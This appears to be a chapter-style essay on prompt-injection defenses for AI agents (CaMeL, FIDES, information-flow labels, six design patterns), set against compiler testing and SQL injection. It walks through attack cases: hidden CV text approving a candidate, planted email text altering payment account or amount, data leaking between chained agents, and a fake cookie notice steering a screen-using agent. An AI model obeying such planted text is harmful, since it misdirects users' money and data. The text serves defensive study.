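The geometric theorems also cover classifiers based on exact rules, such as a program that checks whether a file is valid. Many valid files are one character away from an invalid one, and the program should give those two files different answers. It therefore has adversarial examples in the error-region sense only if it applies the rule wrongly.

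Programs often apply exact rules wrongly. A compiler translates a program written in a language such as C into instructions for a processor. The C standard specifies what most programs must do, so a tester can show that a translation is wrong without relying on a loosely defined concept.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The standard leaves the effect of some code open, and lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. Csmith avoids relying on any of them, so each program it writes has only one correct result. The researchers then followed these steps:

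1. Translate the same random program with several compilers.
2. Run all the translations. Each prints a number calculated from the final values of the program's variables.
3. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and it is probably the one in the minority.

Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including some used for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In one case, the translated program treated 1 as greater than 255. Most compiler developers relied on fixed sets of tests, which had missed these bugs, much as a fixed set of old jailbreaks misses new ones.

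One of the compilers was CompCert, whose developers had a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith still found errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, and these made it silently produce wrong instructions. Yang and colleagues found no errors in its middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it more efficient, though they found such errors in every other compiler. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong translations, after about six years of processor time.

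The tests covered only part of the language. For example, Csmith did not generate programs with text strings, decimal arithmetic or functions that call themselves. It also generated programs at random and did not search for weaknesses specific to CompCert. Still, it found errors in all the other compilers and none in CompCert's proved stages, which is good evidence that the proof made a difference.

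If a proof like this describes either of the two languages wrongly, the compiler can match the description perfectly and still produce wrong instructions. Yang and colleagues add that proofs seldom cover a whole system, because they usually leave out the standard libraries and the code that reads files.

### What a developer gains and gives up

Anyone who knows the language can read a compiler's code and look for the cause of an error. The compiler that treated 1 as greater than 255 was the Ubuntu Linux developers' modified version of GCC, a widely used compiler. The unmodified version translated the same program correctly, so the fault had to be in the modifications. Developers had already fixed most of the bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in GCC and LLVM, another common compiler.

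The firewall's rules have some of these advantages too. Floris and colleagues could see which patterns the rewritten attacks avoided, and an expert could change those patterns. But the firewall can't be proved correct, because nobody has a complete description of what an attack looks like. A proof could show only that the program applies its 62 patterns as written, and an attacker could still get through by avoiding them.

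Trained networks became popular for filtering spam, recognizing objects in photographs and holding conversations because people could not write adequate rules for those tasks. A developer who goes back to rules gives up the ability to handle many of the inputs that a trained network can handle.

Sometimes a developer can replace the loose question of whether an input is an attack with an exact one. For instance, a website can stop SQL injection by keeping what a visitor types separate from the database command, so it does not have to recognize attacks.

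## Systems that limit what an input can do

SQL injection is possible when a website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types. SQL is the language in which programs give commands to most databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers with the following command, and puts the visitor's text between the quotation marks:

SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = '…'

The name Baker causes no trouble, but the apostrophe in O'Brien ends the quoted text early, so the database treats "Brien" as part of the command. This only produces an error message. However, a visitor who knows SQL can put a working command after the apostrophe and read or delete the shop's records.

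A parameterized query prevents this without a filter. The website sends the database a command with a placeholder for the surname, and sends the surname separately. Because the database works out the structure of the command before it uses the surname, nothing a visitor types can become a command. The database only compares the surname with the ones it has stored. A visitor can still type somebody else's name, so the shop also needs a rule about who may see which records.

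### Why a prompt has no placeholder

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them. For example, a recruiter's program might ask a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it. These measures make the attack less likely to work, but nothing in the model enforces the separation between instructions and data as a database does.

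David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. He advises assuming that attackers can trick the model, and using ordinary code to restrict what it can do. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A stranger cannot send mail from your account, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to either.

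The problem was still open in 2026. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a June talk by Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP. Fogel discussed Meta's "rule of two", which says that an agent acting without human approval should have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Fogel called the rule helpful but incomplete, because attacks have worked against agents with only two of these properties. For instance, an agent that cannot send anything out may still be able to delete files.

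### Paying an invoice with CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich built CaMeL (2025) to give agents a separation like the one in a parameterized query. Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the invoice that Northside Roofing emailed today. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: find today's email from Northside Roofing, extract the account number and the amount, and pay that amount to that account.
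2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and with the people who may read it.
3. A second model reads the email and returns the account number and the amount. This model has no tools, so it cannot forward the user's mail even if the email tells it to.
4. The interpreter gives both values the email's labels, because they came from the email. Anything calculated from them gets the same labels.
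5. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy, which is also ordinary code. If the policy requires an account number from a trusted source, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user to approve it.

The use of two models comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains a flaw in that design which CaMeL's labels correct. Planted text can make the second model return the attacker's address or account number, and the system then sends the document or the money there, even though its plan was sound.

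The table shows what text planted in the roofing company's email could achieve:

| Aim of the planted text | Result with CaMeL |
|---|---|
| Make a second payment or forward the user's mail | Fails, because the plan has no such step |
| Send private data to a stranger | Fails if the policy checks who may read the data |
| Replace the account number | Changes the value, and succeeds if the policy accepts account numbers from emails |
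| Raise the amount from €480 to €840 | Changes the value, and succeeds if the policy checks only the account |
| Change the wording of a summary | Succeeds |

A strict policy would prevent both changes to the payment. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a policy that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. The system checks such rules against every path through the plan before running any tool, so it can reject a bad plan and ask for a better one. But under this rule, the assistant could never pay an emailed invoice by itself.

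If the user has saved the roofing company's account number, the plan can use that number instead of one from the email. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a system that can also tie a payment to the exact recipient and amount in the user's request and allow it only once. This works if the request states the amount, as in "pay Northside Roofing €480". If the user writes only "pay the invoice", the amount has to come from the email, and the system can check only that the number appears there. Someone posing as the roofing company could then send a false invoice with no hidden instructions, a fraud that also works on human bookkeepers. A spending limit would at least cap the loss.

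### How well CaMeL works in tests

AgentDojo is a standard test for agents, with 97 tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software. It plants instructions in the emails, files and web pages that the agent reads. *ToolFence* compared CaMeL with an undefended agent on AgentDojo and three other tests, using the model Qwen3-max for both:

| Test | Main kind of attack | Attack success, without and with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with CaMeL |
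|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Text planted in data | 21.2%, 0.0% | 66.3%, 43.1% |
| ASB | Text planted in data or in the agent's memory | 40.2%, 10.4% | 71.5%, 45.3% |
| MCPTox | Text planted in tool descriptions | 38.1%, 12.3% | 67.2%, 44.4% |
| AgentLAB | Attacks spread over many steps | 76.3%, 35.2% | 62.4%, 40.1% |

CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent completed about a third fewer tasks. The attacks in MCPTox probably succeeded more often because CaMeL's planning model treats the tool descriptions as trusted input. Like a certificate, CaMeL's guarantee covers only a stated set of attacks, in this case those that arrive through data it labels as untrusted.

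Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo to a system in which one agent delegates work to several others. Across five models, CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so the improvement came from keeping untrusted text away from the planning model. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but they warn against concluding that it is robust, because stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

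Developers who copy only part of CaMeL's design may lose its protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified version that keeps the ordinary agent and checks its operating-system commands against a policy based on the user's request. This version did not measurably reduce attacks on any of five models. The model that chose the commands still read the planted text. The paper's conclusion applies only to this adaptation, not to CaMeL itself.

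### Labels that restrict where data can go

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a decades-old technique that attaches labels to data and restricts where the data can go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied it to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has two labels:

- Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. A result is untrusted if anything that went into it was.
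- Confidentiality is a list of people who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Policies use these labels to decide which actions to allow. For example, a policy may allow a payment only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it, and an email only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

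CaMeL writes its whole plan in advance, whereas FIDES plans one step at a time and can adjust to earlier results. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can open the variable, but FIDES then treats all the model's later decisions as untrusted, and its policies stop those decisions from triggering payments and similar actions.

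FIDES can also have a second model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. Planted text can change the answer, but a yes or no is too short to carry new instructions. A policy can therefore let the planning model read the answer and still take actions.

In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. None succeeded against any agent with policy checks, including the ordinary one. The checks therefore stop the attacks, and hiding text in variables mainly lets the agent do more work despite the checks. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

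| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because the policies already allowed most of them and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as does paying an emailed invoice. FIDES blocks such tasks on purpose.

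### Six designs for narrower agents

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that an agent built for every purpose can be reliably safe with current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs:

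| Design | How it works | What planted text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Which listed action runs, if the text is in the user's request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
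| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads untrusted text | The values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values that the program uses |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes the reply | The database search made from the request |

One example of map-reduce is an assistant that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. An ordinary agent doing this task might follow an instruction planted in one file and send other files to the attacker. With map-reduce, the planted file can at worst be counted as an invoice, which the attacker could also achieve by sending an actual invoice.

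### Agents that call other agents or use a screen

Protecting each agent separately does not always protect a group of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by its own CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, another sent messages, and a coordinator gave instructions to both. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague. Text planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its instructions to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the applicants' data to an outside address.

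The remedy resembles a parameterized query. The coordinator sends a fixed instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and passes the content separately as a value hidden from the other agent's planning model. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect. A tool called "send money" has a clear meaning that a policy can refer to, but the effect of a click depends on what is at that position on the screen. The planning model also has to prepare for many possible screens without seeing any of them. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that a typical plan needed about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an ordinary agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, their system completed 31 on the first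 try and 62 within five tries.

Planted content could not add steps to these plans, but it could influence which branch the agent followed, which the researchers call branch steering. For example, many plans include a branch for closing cookie notices. The researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's website. They tried checking the screen with additional models, but the attacks still got through, and broader checks interfered with ordinary tasks.

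### Plans, policies and approvals

The designs that give the strongest protection cannot handle some ordinary requests. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, nobody can write the plan before reading the list. Costa and colleagues found that the right steps depended on what the agent read in about 43% of AgentDojo's messaging tasks and 44% of its banking tasks, but in only 5% of its office tasks. Most of the ordinary failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues saw with CaMeL also came from fixing the plan too early. On a test with industrial maintenance data, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Better models seem to reduce this loss, but they still cannot plan for information they can get only by reading the data.

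People also have to write the policies and label the data correctly. If the payment policy checks the account but not the amount, the interpreter will enforce it perfectly and still pay €840 instead of €480. Fogel reported that lists of approved commands had made some attacks easier, because they already included the commands the attacker needed.

The software that tracks the labels can also contain mistakes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a mathematical model of such agents and proves that, within it, untrusted data cannot influence any value labeled as trusted. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the same work found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some influences. Suppose a program sets a value to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an email mentions a refund. If the email does not mention one, the value stays "no" and may keep its trusted label, even though the email determined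 it.

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user to approve it. Willison warns that people who get such requests constantly start agreeing to everything, and points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a fraudulent email when he was tired from jet lag. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the system needs to ask only about actions that break a policy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that agents completed with the model o3-mini:

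| Agent | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 |
| Asks only when a policy check fails | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 18.8 |
| FIDES, with a planning model that knows the policies | about 17 |

The last agent can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email. If the email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user approves the email once instead of ten separate actions. But if the user overlooks a planted line, the planning model will read that line as trusted text.

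### When the answer is the harm

All these systems protect a user from text that someone else wrote. They treat the user's own request as trusted, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a weapon, the only step in the plan is to write an answer. There may be no planted text to isolate and no tool to block, so the developer still has to rely on refusal training and filters.

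Planted text can cause the same difficulty when the user asks the model to judge it. A recruiter's system can prevent text in a CV from triggering emails or changing other candidates' scores. But it cannot prevent the text from influencing that CV's own score, because the model has to read the CV to score it. David C advises that a language model may not be a good fit for a system where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

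Costa and colleagues note that an email can contain instructions that make the summary come out empty, even when the agent's plan and tool calls are exactly what the user wanted. If the user then misses a deadline mentioned in the email, there was no forbidden action for a policy to block.
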